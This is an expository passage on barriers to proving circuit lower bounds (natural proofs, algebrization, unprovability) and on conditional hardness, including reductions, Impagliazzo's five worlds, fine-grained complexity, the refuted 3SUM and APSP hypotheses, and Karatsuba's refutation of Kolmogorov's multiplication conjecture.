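If g is random, each of the four parts, g, NOT g, g XOR f and NOT (g XOR f), is a uniformly random function. If fewer than a quarter of functions had μ at least t/4, some g would give all four parts a value below t/4, and μ(f) would be less than t, a contradiction. So at least a quarter of functions have μ at least t/4, which means a measure of this kind cannot single out one hard function.

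### How a natural property breaks cryptography

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random key into a longer string that no fast test can distinguish from random bits. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to turn one into a pseudorandom function, whose whole truth table looks random.

A generator that stretches 100 bits to 200 can turn a 100-bit key into a function on ten-bit inputs. To evaluate the function, we run the generator on the key and keep the left half of the output if the first input bit is 0 and the right half if it is 1. We then run the generator on that half, use the second input bit to choose a half again, and continue through all ten bits. The function's value is the first bit of the last half kept. The key determines all 1,024 entries of the truth table, but computing any one entry takes only ten runs of the generator, so every function built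 this way has a small circuit.

Suppose some property is constructive, large and useful. Because it is useful, no table made from a key has it. Because it is large, some fraction of random tables have it, say one in 1,024. Someone who receives 5,000 tables from an unknown source can check each one for the property. If the tables are random, at least one has it with probability above 99%; if they all come from keys, none does. At about a million steps per table, the test takes about five billion steps, while trying all 2¹⁰⁰ keys would take about 10³⁰ steps.

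The same test breaks the generator itself. The full table uses the generator in 1,023 places. If we replace these outputs with truly random bits, one place at a time, the probability that the table has the property rises from 0 to 1/1,024 over the 1,023 replacements, so at least one replacement raises it by about one in a million or more. That replacement only changes one block of 200 bits from generator output to truly random bits, so the test distinguishes the two slightly better than guessing.

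These numbers only illustrate the method, because the theorem is about large n. The test takes 2^(O(n)) steps, and the key can have length k = nᶜ for any constant c, so the test can take as few as 2^(O(k^(1/c))) steps. The theorem is therefore that if some polynomial-time generator withstands attacks of size 2^(k^ε) for some ε > 0, no natural proof can give a superpolynomial lower bound for general circuits. Razborov and Rudich cite a generator that is widely believed to be this secure. It is based on the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find x from the remainder when gˣ is divided by a prime.

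Unlike relativization, this barrier is conditional, and its hypothesis is itself a claim of hardness. The hypothesis even implies P ≠ NP, so the hardness that people want to prove is an obstacle to proving it. The implication holds because the key certifies that a string came from the generator. If P = NP, a fast program could recognise such strings, and no generator would be secure.

Following an observation by Avi Wigderson, Razborov and Rudich showed that no natural proof can establish that discrete logarithms need exponential-size circuits, whether or not they do. This result does not assume that secure pseudorandom generators exist. Discrete logarithms are hard on typical inputs if they are hard on any, so a natural proof of the bound would establish that the generator based on them is secure. But the property used in the proof would then break that generator, which is a contradiction.

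Several earlier methods fall outside the barrier. Diagonalization uses one program's ability to simulate others, which a random function lacks. The monotone lower bound for clique has no obvious version of largeness, because nobody has found a workable definition of a random monotone function. Shannon's counting argument uses the property of having no small circuit, which is large and useful, but gives no fast way to test for it.

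### IP = PSPACE and algebrization

By 1990 researchers had a method that could get past relativization. It came from interactive proofs, in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a polynomial-time verifier that a statement is true. The verifier can use random numbers and does not trust the prover. IP is the class of problems whose yes answers can be established this way with only a small chance of error. In 1988 Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle relative to which IP does not even contain every problem whose no answers have short certificates. Two years later Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, building on a protocol by Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan.

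The key step, called arithmetization, turns a Boolean formula into a polynomial. The formula "a or b" becomes p(a, b) = a + b − ab, which equals the formula's value when a and b are 0 or 1 but also makes sense for other numbers. Suppose the prover claims that the formula has three satisfying assignments. The verifier can check this as follows, with all arithmetic done modulo the prime 1,009:

1. The prover sends a polynomial q(a), which should equal p(a, 0) + p(a, 1) = a + 1. The verifier checks that q(0) + q(1) = 1 + 2 = 3.
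2. The verifier picks a random value for a, say 5. The claim is now that p(5, 0) + p(5, 1) = q(5) = 6.
3. The prover sends r(b), which should equal p(5, b) = 5 − 4b. The verifier checks that r(0) + r(1) = 5 + 1 = 6.
4. The verifier picks a random value for b, say 7, and computes both r(7) and p(5, 7). Both are −23, so the verifier accepts.

A prover who claimed four assignments would need to send a different polynomial in step 1, such as 2a + 1. This agrees with a + 1 only at a = 0, so the prover is left with another false claim to defend unless the random value is 0, which has probability 1 in 1,009. With n variables the verifier needs only n rounds, even though the sum has 2ⁿ terms.

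The proof does not relativize because of step 4. If the formula contains a gate that queries an oracle, the verifier needs the gate's value at inputs such as 5 and 7, but the oracle is defined only on inputs of 0 and 1.

IP = PSPACE also shows that oracle results can be misleading evidence. In 1981 Charles Bennett and John Gill proved the result stated in their title, *Relative to a Random Oracle A, P^A ≠ NP^A ≠ co-NP^A with Probability 1*. IP and PSPACE likewise differ for a random oracle with probability 1, but they are equal without an oracle, so Bennett and Gill's result is not reliable evidence for P ≠ NP.

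Arithmetization later produced circuit lower bounds. In 1998 Harry Buhrman, Fortnow and Thomas Thierauf combined it with diagonalization to prove that MA_EXP, the class of problems whose yes answers a randomised program can check in exponential time given a certificate, has no polynomial-size circuits. Their proof avoids both the relativization and natural proofs barriers, so those two no longer covered all known techniques. In *Algebrization* (2008), Aaronson and Wigderson added a third barrier that covers the combination of arithmetization and diagonalization.

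Algebrization strengthens the oracle in the way that arithmetization requires. An extension Ã of an oracle A is a family of low-degree polynomials that agree with A when the inputs are bits and can also be evaluated at other numbers. A containment C ⊆ D algebrizes if C^A ⊆ D^Ã for every oracle A and every extension Ã of A. A separation C ⊄ D algebrizes if C^Ã ⊄ D^A for every such A and Ã. The containment PSPACE ⊆ IP algebrizes because the verifier can query Ã in the final step.

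An extension can be far more informative than the oracle alone. If no variable in Ã is raised to a power above one, a single query to Ã is enough to count the n-bit inputs on which A is true, because their number is 2ⁿ times the value of Ã at (½, …, ½). For "a or b", that value is ¾, so the count is 4 × ¾ = 3.

Aaronson and Wigderson prove that algebrizing proofs cannot settle P versus NP in either direction. To rule out algebrizing proofs of P ≠ NP, they choose a PSPACE-complete oracle A with a polynomial extension Ã that is also PSPACE-complete, so that NP^Ã = P^A. To rule out algebrizing proofs of P = NP, they consider the problem of deciding whether A is true on at least one n-bit input. If a program queries the extension at far fewer than 2ⁿ points, some polynomial of degree at most two in each variable is zero at all those points but equals 1 on some n-bit input, so the program cannot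 distinguish it from the zero polynomial.

The same paper shows that even raising the circuit lower bounds for NP from a small multiple of n to superlinear would need non-algebrizing techniques.

In November 2025, *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String*, by Chen, Hu and Ren, extended this barrier. If a function has no small circuits, its truth table is missing from the list of all truth tables that small circuits compute, so the paper studied how hard it is to find a string missing from a list. In the version it studied, Alice and Bob each hold a list of m strings of n bits, and must agree on a string that is not the bitwise XOR of any of her strings with any of his. A random guess is wrong with probability at most m²/2ⁿ. Reducing the error well below that can require exchanging roughly m bits, even in protocols with unusual forms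 of randomness.

From bounds like this they derive two new barriers and some evidence for a third:

- Proving that some problem solvable by a randomised program in 2^(O(n)) steps needs more than linear-size circuits requires non-algebrizing techniques. An earlier barrier of this kind used extensions of degree two in each variable; the new one uses extensions of degree one.
- For a somewhat larger class, which also allows a program to discard unwanted random outcomes, such techniques are necessary to prove a superlinear bound at every sufficiently large input length. Known methods give superpolynomial bounds for this class, but only at infinitely many lengths.
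- The bound of Buhrman, Fortnow and Thierauf stops just below half-exponential size, meaning a function h with h(h(n)) roughly equal to 2ⁿ. Within a natural subclass that includes their hard problem, algebrizing methods cannot go beyond half-exponential size.

Chen, Hu and Ren also report that every superpolynomial lower bound for general circuits known to them algebrizes.

### Is there a natural proofs barrier for algebraic circuits?

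Algebraic circuits, which add and multiply instead of applying logic gates, have no comparable barrier based on a widely accepted assumption. Aaronson's *Arithmetic natural proofs theory is sought* pointed out this gap. The usual lower bounds still have the same three features. *Succinct Hitting Sets and Barriers to Proving Algebraic Circuits Lower Bounds* (Forbes, Shpilka and Volk, 2017) describes the standard method, which uses a polynomial's coefficients to compute a number that is zero for every easy polynomial and nonzero for the target.

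For example, if the polynomial s + tx + uy + vxy is a product (a + bx)(c + dy), then s = ac, t = bc, u = ad and v = bd, so sv − tu = 0. For 1 + xy, sv − tu = 1, so 1 + xy is not such a product. This test is constructive because sv − tu is easy to compute. It is automatically large because a nonzero polynomial such as sv − tu is rarely zero at a random point.

The algebraic barrier lacks the cryptographic evidence that supports the Boolean one. Boolean circuits can probably compute pseudorandom functions, but it is unclear whether small algebraic circuits can compute polynomials whose coefficients look random to other algebraic circuits. Forbes and colleagues prove that the algebraic barrier exists exactly when the coefficient lists of easy polynomials form a hitting set, meaning that every nonzero test polynomial with a small circuit is nonzero on at least one of those lists. They construct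 hitting sets against several restricted classes of tests, which is some evidence for the barrier. In October 2026, *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity*, by Garlík, Gryaznov and colleagues, still listed finding a convincing hardness assumption for the general case as an open problem. If the proofs of VP ≠ VNP announced in November stand and use a nonzero test that has a small circuit and is zero on all easy polynomials, they would show that the barrier does not exist.

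### How Williams proved a bound for ACC⁰

ACC⁰ is the class of problems solvable by polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates, plus gates that test whether the number of 1s among their inputs is divisible by a fixed number m. Before 2010, nobody could even rule out that polynomial-size, depth-three circuits made only of gates that test divisibility by six could solve every problem solvable in exponential time with an NP oracle. Williams (2013) proved in *Non-Uniform ACC Circuit Lower Bounds* that ACC⁰ does not contain all of NEXP, the class of problems whose certificates a program can check in exponential time.

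His proof turns an algorithm into a lower bound. Suppose that every problem in NEXP has polynomial-size ACC⁰ circuits.

1. Take any problem whose certificates a program can check in 2ⁿ steps. A known reduction turns each input of length n into a 3-SAT formula with roughly 2ⁿ clauses, described by a circuit of polynomial size that outputs any requested clause.
2. By the supposition, if the formula is satisfiable, some satisfying assignment also has a short description: a small ACC⁰ circuit that outputs the value of any requested variable.
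3. A program guesses this circuit. It also guesses an ACC⁰ circuit equivalent to the one that describes the clauses, and verifies that they match.
4. It combines the two into a single ACC⁰ circuit that is true for a given clause number exactly when the guessed assignment violates that clause. If this circuit is never true, the guess is correct.
5. Williams found an algorithm that decides whether an ACC⁰ circuit with n inputs is ever true in about 2^(n − n^δ) steps, for some δ > 0, which is faster than trying all 2ⁿ inputs.

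The program would then solve every problem of the original kind in noticeably fewer than 2ⁿ steps. But the nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem rules out such a saving for some of these problems, so the supposition must be false.

The contradiction at the end comes from diagonalization, which the natural proofs barrier does not limit. The algorithm in step 5 depends on the structure of ACC⁰ circuits. It fixes n^δ of the inputs in every possible way, joins the resulting circuits with an OR, and then rewrites the result as a two-layer circuit that a program can evaluate on all settings of the remaining inputs at once. A circuit with oracle gates would not allow this rewriting. Aaronson explained in *State of circuit lower bounds now slightly less humiliating* that the theorem overcomes both the relativization and algebrization barriers, because suitable oracles make it false.

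The relation of Williams's proof to natural proofs is less clear. In *Algorithms versus Circuit Lower Bounds*, Oliveira (2018) stresses that no widely believed conjecture implies that ACC⁰ contains pseudorandom functions. ACC⁰ may therefore have no natural proofs barrier, although Williams's proof would get around one if it exists. Oliveira also describes a later theorem by Williams, which suggests that largeness is the condition to give up. It shows that, for typical circuit classes, NEXP is outside the class if and only if some constructive property is useful against the class. The program that tests the property may need a little extra information for each input length.

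*Progress on the Frontier* explains that Williams and Cody Murray have since replaced NEXP with NQP, which is much closer to NP. NQP is the class of problems whose certificates a program can check in 2^((log n)ᶜ) steps for some constant c. The method could in principle also apply to general circuits. If some program could test the satisfiability of all polynomial-size circuits in 2ⁿ/nᵏ steps, for a large enough fixed k, then NEXP would not have polynomial-size circuits, though this would still be far from proving P ≠ NP.

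### Unprovability

A barrier rules out a family of methods, but a proof can combine methods from different families. Garlík and colleagues point out that someone might give a natural proof of a statement S and then derive a strong circuit lower bound from S by an argument that is not natural. The natural proofs barrier does not rule out this combination.

An independence result shows that neither a statement nor its negation can be proved from given axioms. Razborov and Rudich suggest that the ultimate demonstration of the difficulty of P versus NP might be a proof that it is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. No such proof is known. Paul Cohen used a method called forcing to complete the proof that the continuum hypothesis is independent of ZFC. Forcing cannot directly prove the same of P versus NP, because it never changes the truth of a statement about whole numbers,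 and P versus NP can be written as such a statement.

Results exist for much weaker systems. Razborov proved that if strong enough pseudorandom generators exist, certain fragments of arithmetic cannot prove superpolynomial circuit lower bounds. Jan Krajíček and Razborov conjectured that Extended Frege, a powerful system for propositional logic, has no polynomial-size proof of any superpolynomial circuit lower bound for any function, where proof size is measured against the size of the formula that states the bound. Garlík and colleagues proved an algebraic statement of this kind without assumptions, for a weak system that reasons with polynomials over the two-element field. In that system, every proof of a superpolynomial lower bound for any polynomial must be superpolynomially long. They also showed that a stronger system, roughly at the level of linear algebra, can prove some of the best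 current lower bounds for constant-depth algebraic circuits.

The bounds can be true even if they are unprovable in these systems. Shannon's counting argument shows that almost every Boolean function needs large circuits, so most of the statements covered by Krajíček and Razborov's conjecture are true.

Even a proof that P versus NP is independent of ZFC would not show that NP-complete problems are hard. Leonid Levin described a program that divides its time among all possible programs and checks any certificates they produce. If P = NP, it finds a certificate for every yes input in polynomial time, although the constant factor may be enormous. If P = NP were true but unprovable in ZFC, the program would still do this, but nobody could prove in ZFC that it does.

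### Hard to prove and hard to solve

Relativization and algebrization obstruct proofs of P = NP as much as proofs of P ≠ NP, so they are not evidence for either. The natural proofs barrier obstructs only proofs of lower bounds, but citing it as evidence for P ≠ NP would be circular, because it depends on the existence of secure pseudorandom generators, which already implies P ≠ NP.

The barriers weaken one argument for P = NP, which is that if P ≠ NP, we might expect somebody to have proved it after more than fifty years. Much of the effort so far went into methods that could not have worked, so the absence of a proof, which could otherwise count slightly in favour of P = NP, counts for even less. But a lower bound being hard to prove is not evidence that it is true. Before 2002, nobody could prove that primality testing takes more than polynomial time, and the polynomial-time algorithm found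 that year showed that the claim was false.

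## Hardness that depends on an unproved assumption

Nobody can yet prove that 3-SAT or the travelling salesman problem takes more than polynomial time, but it is often easy to prove that one problem is at least as hard as another. Such proofs use reductions. If problem A reduces to problem B and A is hard, then B must be hard too, though the hardness of A is still an assumption.

### From 3-SAT to Independent Set

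An independent set in a graph is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. The Independent Set problem is to decide whether a graph has an independent set of k vertices. It looks quite unlike 3-SAT, which is about making every clause of a formula true, but 3-SAT reduces to it. Take this formula with three clauses:

(x OR y OR z) AND (NOT x OR NOT y OR z) AND (NOT x OR y OR NOT z)

1. Draw three vertices for each clause, one for each of its entries, and join them in a triangle. This gives nine vertices and nine edges.
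2. Join every two vertices that contradict each other. The x in the first clause gets an edge to each NOT x. The NOT y in the second clause gets an edge to each y, and the NOT z in the third clause gets an edge to each z. The graph now has 15 edges.
3. Ask whether the graph has an independent set of three vertices.

An independent set contains at most one vertex of each triangle, so an independent set of three vertices must contain one entry from every clause. No two of these entries contradict each other, so we can make them all true at once. For example, y from the first clause, z from the second and y from the third form an independent set. Setting y and z to true makes the formula true, whatever x is.

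The converse also holds. If an assignment makes the formula true, we can pick one true entry from each clause, and the chosen vertices have no edges between them. With x true and y and z false, the chosen vertices are x, NOT y and NOT z.

A formula with m clauses gives a graph with 3m vertices, and a program can build the graph without determining whether the formula can be made true. An algorithm that solves Independent Set in n³ steps on n vertices would therefore solve 3-SAT with m clauses in 27m³ steps, plus the time to build the graph, and so refute the assumption that 3-SAT is hard. Any polynomial-time algorithm for Independent Set would also refute it, so if 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, neither does Independent Set. Translating in the other direction, from Independent Set to 3-SAT, would show only that Independent Set is no harder than 3-SAT, which is also true of every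 easy problem.

### NP-completeness

In 1971 Cook proved that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, and Levin reached a similar result independently in the Soviet Union. A modern version of the proof converts the program that checks certificates for a given instance into a polynomial-size circuit whose inputs are the certificate's bits. We give each certificate bit and each gate its own variable, and write short clauses that force each gate's variable to match the gate's output. For an AND gate g with inputs a and b, the clauses are (NOT g OR a), (NOT g OR b) and (g OR NOT a OR NOT b). One more clause requires the circuit's output to be true. The whole formula is satisfiable exactly when some certificate passes the check.

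Reductions can be chained. Every problem in NP reduces to 3-SAT, and 3-SAT reduces to Independent Set, so every problem in NP reduces to Independent Set. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every problem in NP reduces to it. Richard Karp used chains of reductions in 1972 to prove that 21 problems from different fields are NP-complete, and researchers have since added thousands more. Either all NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms or none do.

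Engineers who could not schedule a factory optimally and chemists who could not predict how a molecule folds had, in effect, been working on the same question. NP-completeness thus makes many separate failures evidence about one conjecture. But it describes only a problem's worst case. Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) points out that one NP-complete problem may be quick to solve on most instances that arise in practice while another is not.

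Some problems in NP, most famously factoring, seem hard but are probably not NP-complete. The yes-or-no version of factoring is to decide whether a number has a factor below a given limit, and the list of the number's prime factors certifies either answer. If such a problem were NP-complete, every problem in NP would have short certificates for its "no" answers, which most researchers doubt. Factoring could therefore turn out to be easy even if P ≠ NP.

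### The main assumptions in order of strength

One assumption is stronger than another if it implies the other and the reverse implication is not known. In this table, each assumption implies the ones above it:

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | Every fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem fails on some inputs |
| NP is hard on average | For some NP problem, a program can quickly generate random instances such that every fast algorithm fails on a noticeable share of them |
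| One-way functions exist | Some function is easy to compute and hard to invert on typical outputs |
| Factoring is hard | Every fast algorithm fails on almost all products of two large random primes |

A function f is one-way if a program can compute it in polynomial time, but no fast randomised algorithm can reliably undo it. Given f(x) for a random n-bit x, the algorithm's chance of finding any input with that output must shrink faster than 1/nᶜ for every constant c. If factoring is hard, multiplying two random primes is one-way.

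*Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (Andrews, 2011), a set of lecture notes, explains why one-way functions cannot exist if P = NP. Given an output of such a function f, anyone can check a guess x by computing f(x), so if P = NP, finding a correct x would also be easy. A program could recover a 100-bit input with 100 yes-or-no questions, starting with "Does some input with this output begin with 0?"

Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass linked one-way functions to the compression problem of computing the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a fixed polynomial time limit. Their theorem, as stated in *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026), is that one-way functions exist if and only if this problem is mildly hard on average. This means that, for some fixed polynomial p, every fast algorithm gets the length wrong for at least a 1/p(n) share of n-bit strings.

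Lattice assumptions belong at the same level as the factoring assumption, although nobody has shown that either implies the other. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. One lattice problem, learning with errors, is to recover secret numbers from many linear equations whose right-hand sides are all slightly wrong. If the equations were exact, eliminating the unknowns one at a time would solve them quickly. With errors, each elimination step combines the errors until they hide the answer. Shor's quantum algorithm factors numbers in polynomial time, so cryptographers have turned to lattices for encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

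### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that differ in which of these assumptions are true. He illustrated them with a story about the teacher who asked the young Gauss's class to add the numbers from 1 to 100. The teacher, Professor Grouse, wants revenge and looks for problems that Gauss cannot solve. Grouse must be able to show the class an answer afterwards, so he can only use problems whose solutions are easy to check.

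- Algorithmica: P = NP, or something close to it holds. Gauss can turn any method of checking a solution into a method of finding one, so Grouse has no chance. Eavesdroppers can break every code in the same way.
- Heuristica: NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average. Hard instances exist, but finding them is itself hard. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss more than a day.
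- Pessiland: NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist. Grouse can easily produce problems that defeat Gauss, but he cannot solve them either.
- Minicrypt: one-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography is impossible. Grouse picks x, computes y = f(x) and asks for an input with output y. He knows an answer and Gauss cannot find one. People who already share a secret key can communicate privately.
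- Cryptomania: public-key cryptography is possible, so two people can agree on a secret while everyone listens. Grouse and a favourite pupil can choose a problem aloud in class that they can both solve and Gauss cannot.

P ≠ NP rules out little more than Algorithmica. In Heuristica, typical instances of NP problems are easy even though P ≠ NP. A theorem that aligning AI systems is hard if P ≠ NP would have the same limitation, because the hard cases might be systems that nobody would ever build.

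Heuristica would still differ from Algorithmica in practice, because the time needed to solve a problem can grow with the time spent thinking it up. Impagliazzo considered a chain of problems in which each solution leads to the next problem and solving takes twice as long as thinking up. Time spent on earlier problems counts as time spent thinking up the next one, so the total time triples with every problem. After ten problems, the total is 59,049 times as long as it took to think up the first.

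Pessiland shows that hard typical instances are not enough for cryptography, because the legitimate user must already know their solutions. Suppose a program turns random bits into a problem together with its solution. If one-way functions do not exist, an eavesdropper can usually work back from the problem to random bits that produce it, then run the program on those bits to get a solution. *Quantum Pessiland* (2026) notes that almost all classical cryptography implies one-way functions, though some quantum cryptography may be possible without them.

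No one has proved which world we live in. In *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe whether worst-case hardness of NP implies average-case hardness as a central open problem. The best partial answer is a 2021 theorem by Shuichi Hirahara about the polynomial hierarchy, a class that extends NP with conditions such as "there is a move such that for every reply there is a further move...". He showed that if every problem in this class is easy on average, then every one can be solved in the worst case in 2^(O(n/log n)) steps, which is still far from polynomial. Goldberg and colleagues show that improving this bound to polynomial is equivalent to proving a relation between two problems about compressing strings, and that no relativizing argument can prove this relation.

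A similar obstacle separates Minicrypt from Cryptomania. Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich constructed an oracle relative to which one-way functions exist but public-key cryptography does not, so no relativizing proof can derive public-key cryptography from one-way functions. Conversely, any method of agreeing on a secret in public yields a one-way function.

In 1995 Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was closest to reality, but he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". Every public-key system then believed secure relied on factoring or discrete logarithms. He saw no theoretical reason for these problems to be hard. The only evidence he saw was that people had failed to solve them for twenty years, but the algorithms had improved greatly in that time.

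### Hardness within P

P ≠ NP has no bearing on whether a problem with an n²-step algorithm could be solved in n^1.9 steps, because both are polynomial. The difference matters for large inputs, but unconditional lower bounds are again unavailable. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) explains that the natural way to prove a lower bound on time is through circuits, and nobody has proved a superlinear circuit lower bound for any function in NP. Fine-grained complexity therefore uses reductions too, but they must preserve exponents. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) defines a fine-grained reduction from A to B, with respect to running times a(n) and b(n), as one that turns any algorithm for B that takes O(b(n)^(1−ε)) steps, for some ε > 0, into one for A that takes O(a(n)^(1−δ)) steps, for some δ > 0.

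Williams reduced CNF-SAT, which is satisfiability with clauses of any length, to Orthogonal Vectors. This problem asks whether N lists of bits include two that never have a 1 in the same position. The obvious method compares all pairs, which takes about N² steps.

We split the n variables of a formula into two halves, each with 2^(n/2) possible settings. For each setting, we write a vector with one position per clause, containing 0 if the setting already makes that clause true and 1 if it does not. Two settings from different halves make the whole formula true exactly when every clause has a 0 in at least one of their vectors, that is, when the two vectors are orthogonal.

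In the three-clause formula above, setting x to true satisfies only the first clause, so its vector is 011. Setting y and z to false satisfies the other two clauses, so its vector is 100. The vectors share no 1, and together the settings satisfy the formula. (Two extra positions, 10 for one half and 01 for the other, prevent matches within a half.)

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is that no algorithm solves CNF-SAT with n variables in (2 − ε)ⁿ steps for any fixed ε > 0. If it holds, no algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors can be noticeably faster than comparing all pairs. CNF-SAT reduces to Orthogonal Vectors by splitting the variables into two halves and creating a vector for every assignment to each half. Each half then has N = 2^(n/2) vectors, or about a billion for 60 variables. If Orthogonal Vectors took N^1.9 steps, CNF-SAT would take about 2^(0.95n), or 1.93ⁿ, which would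 contradict SETH.

### Shared evidence or a shared mistake

The usual argument for conditional results is that they transfer evidence from one problem to another. Thousands of people have failed to find a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. A reduction from 3-SAT to a new problem makes those failures evidence that the new problem is hard too, even if few people have worked on it. When reductions run both ways, as they do between NP-complete problems, failures on either problem are evidence that both are hard.

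A sceptic can reply that a thousand theorems that assume the same hypothesis give no more evidence for it than one does. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published faster algorithms for 3SUM (deciding whether three of n numbers sum to zero) and for all-pairs shortest paths, refuting two standard hypotheses of the field. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the central algorithm and checked the main results in Lean. Alman and Vassilevska Williams reworked the proof and take responsibility for it. Many lower bounds that depended on the two hypotheses lost their support at once. *Unconditional Boolean Dynamic Lower Bounds from Disjointness* (2026) describes the affected reductions as intact, "but with no valid source of hardness."

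Reductions do transfer evidence of hardness between problems, but counting the problems can exaggerate how much there is. Failed attempts are separate evidence only if they used different ideas. Many researchers had considered one triangle-finding problem among the most reliably hard in the field, and both 3SUM and shortest paths reduce to it. Fast matrix multiplication seemed useless for this problem because the method computes every entry of a large table, while the problem needs only a few. Getting around this one limitation was enough to speed up algorithms for the whole group.

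However, if a hypothesis fails, the problems whose hardness depended on it may still be hard. For example, the evidence that it takes roughly n² steps to decide whether a rod can move between two positions among n line segments without touching any was a reduction from 3SUM. Fischer (2026), in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, recovered the bound under a different hypothesis. A simple version of that hypothesis is that deciding whether a set of whole numbers up to N contains four equally spaced numbers takes roughly N² steps.

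His reduction builds four parallel walls and, for each number in the set, cuts a hole in one wall chosen at random. The rod is so long that it can get through only by sliding straight through four aligned holes, one in each wall, which correspond to equally spaced numbers such as 5, 7, 9 and 11. The new 3SUM algorithm does not seem to extend easily to patterns of four numbers. But the replacement hypothesis is much younger than the one it replaces, so there have been fewer failed attempts to refute it.

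Fischer defends such hypotheses as "signposts" for algorithm designers. He thinks the truth of a hypothesis matters less than whether it correctly marks the limits of current techniques. This is a good reason to keep proving conditional results, but it doesn't support a claim of intrinsic difficulty, since the limits of current techniques are limits on what people know how to do. Alman and Vassilevska Williams value the reductions because each one is also an algorithm, so a faster method for the target problem speeds up the original one.

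### Sharper bounds and greater risk

From P ≠ NP, the reduction to Independent Set yields only that the problem takes more than polynomial time. A stronger assumption about 3-SAT yields more. If 3-SAT with m clauses needs 2^(cm) steps, then Independent Set on n vertices needs about 2^(cn/3), because the graph has three vertices per clause. The price is that there are more ways for the assumption to be false:

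| Assumption | A running time it rules out for n variables | A running time it allows |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | n¹⁰⁰ | n^(log n) |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | 2^(n^0.99) | 2^(n/log n) |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) | 2^(n/log n) | cⁿ for some c > 1 |
| SETH, for long clauses | 1.99ⁿ | 2ⁿ |

If the 3-SAT algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in October 2026 are correct, the last two assumptions are false, but the first two could still be true. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, examined which of the ETH-based bounds would still hold under the weaker assumption that FPT ≠ W[1]. This assumption means that no algorithm can find a clique of k vertices in a graph with n vertices in F(k) · nᶜ steps, where F is any computable function and c is a constant that does not depend on k.

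His method depends on writing a choice of vertices in few bits. It takes about log₂ n bits to specify one of n vertices, so k vertices take k log₂ n bits. Suppose that a reduction turns the clique problem into another problem whose difficulty depends on a parameter p of about that size. An algorithm that takes 2^(o(p)) steps would take fewer than 2^(p/k) = n steps once p is large enough, and this would make finding cliques too easy. (To complete the argument, "large enough" must be something that a program can compute from k.)

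Molter recovered most of the bounds he studied in nearly their old form. One that became weaker is for colouring a graph with as few colours as possible when every edge has an endpoint in some set of p vertices. ETH ruled out algorithms that take 2^(o(p log p)) steps, while the weaker assumption rules out only those that take 2^(O(p)).

The current US standards for encryption and signatures based on lattices use module lattices, whose points follow an additional algebraic pattern. Cryptographers accept the risk that an attacker might be able to exploit this pattern because it makes the systems more efficient. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered by Claude, that solves certain module-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly slower than polynomial time. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports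 that Anthropic also released a Lean formalisation of the main claims. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that three independent researchers reviewed the paper before publication.

The algorithm does not break the standards. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers concluded that at the key sizes in use, it needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. But the computation it needs grows more slowly with key size, so larger keys would add much less security against quantum computers than people had believed. The group expects others to improve the attack. Anthropic reported no better attack on lattices without the extra pattern, and other results it published strengthen the case for those lattices.

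The group recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematical problems. A well-designed hybrid stays secure if at least one of its schemes does. That is a weaker assumption than the security of any particular scheme, but users have to run all of them.

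## Hardness conjectures that were refuted

In 1960 Andrei Kolmogorov ran a seminar in Moscow at which he conjectured that every method for multiplying two n-digit numbers needs on the order of n² steps. The school method takes about that many, because it multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. He reasoned that people had been multiplying for thousands of years and would probably have found a faster method if one existed. Within about a week, Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student at the seminar, found a faster method.

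To compute 47 × 83, the school method needs four small products. Karatsuba's method needs three:

1. Multiply the tens digits, 4 × 8 = 32, and the units digits, 7 × 3 = 21.
2. Add the digits of each number and multiply the sums: (4 + 7) × (8 + 3) = 121.
3. Subtract the first two products: 121 − 32 − 21 = 68. This equals 4 × 3 + 7 × 8, for which the school method needs two products.
4. Put the parts together: 3,200 + 680 + 21 = 3,901.

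The same trick works when the "digits" are halves of longer numbers, and it can be repeated on halves of those halves. Multiplying two 1,024-digit numbers then takes about 3¹⁰ = 59,049 small products, compared with 1,048,576 for the school method. The number of steps for n-digit numbers grows like n^1.585, and later methods reduced it to O(n log n).

Most of the assumptions in the previous section are supported by the same kind of argument as Kolmogorov's. Its weakness was that hardly anyone in those thousands of years had looked for a method that takes fewer steps on very long numbers. The hypotheses refuted in October 2026 had better support, because specialists had spent decades trying to break them.

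### 3SUM and shortest paths

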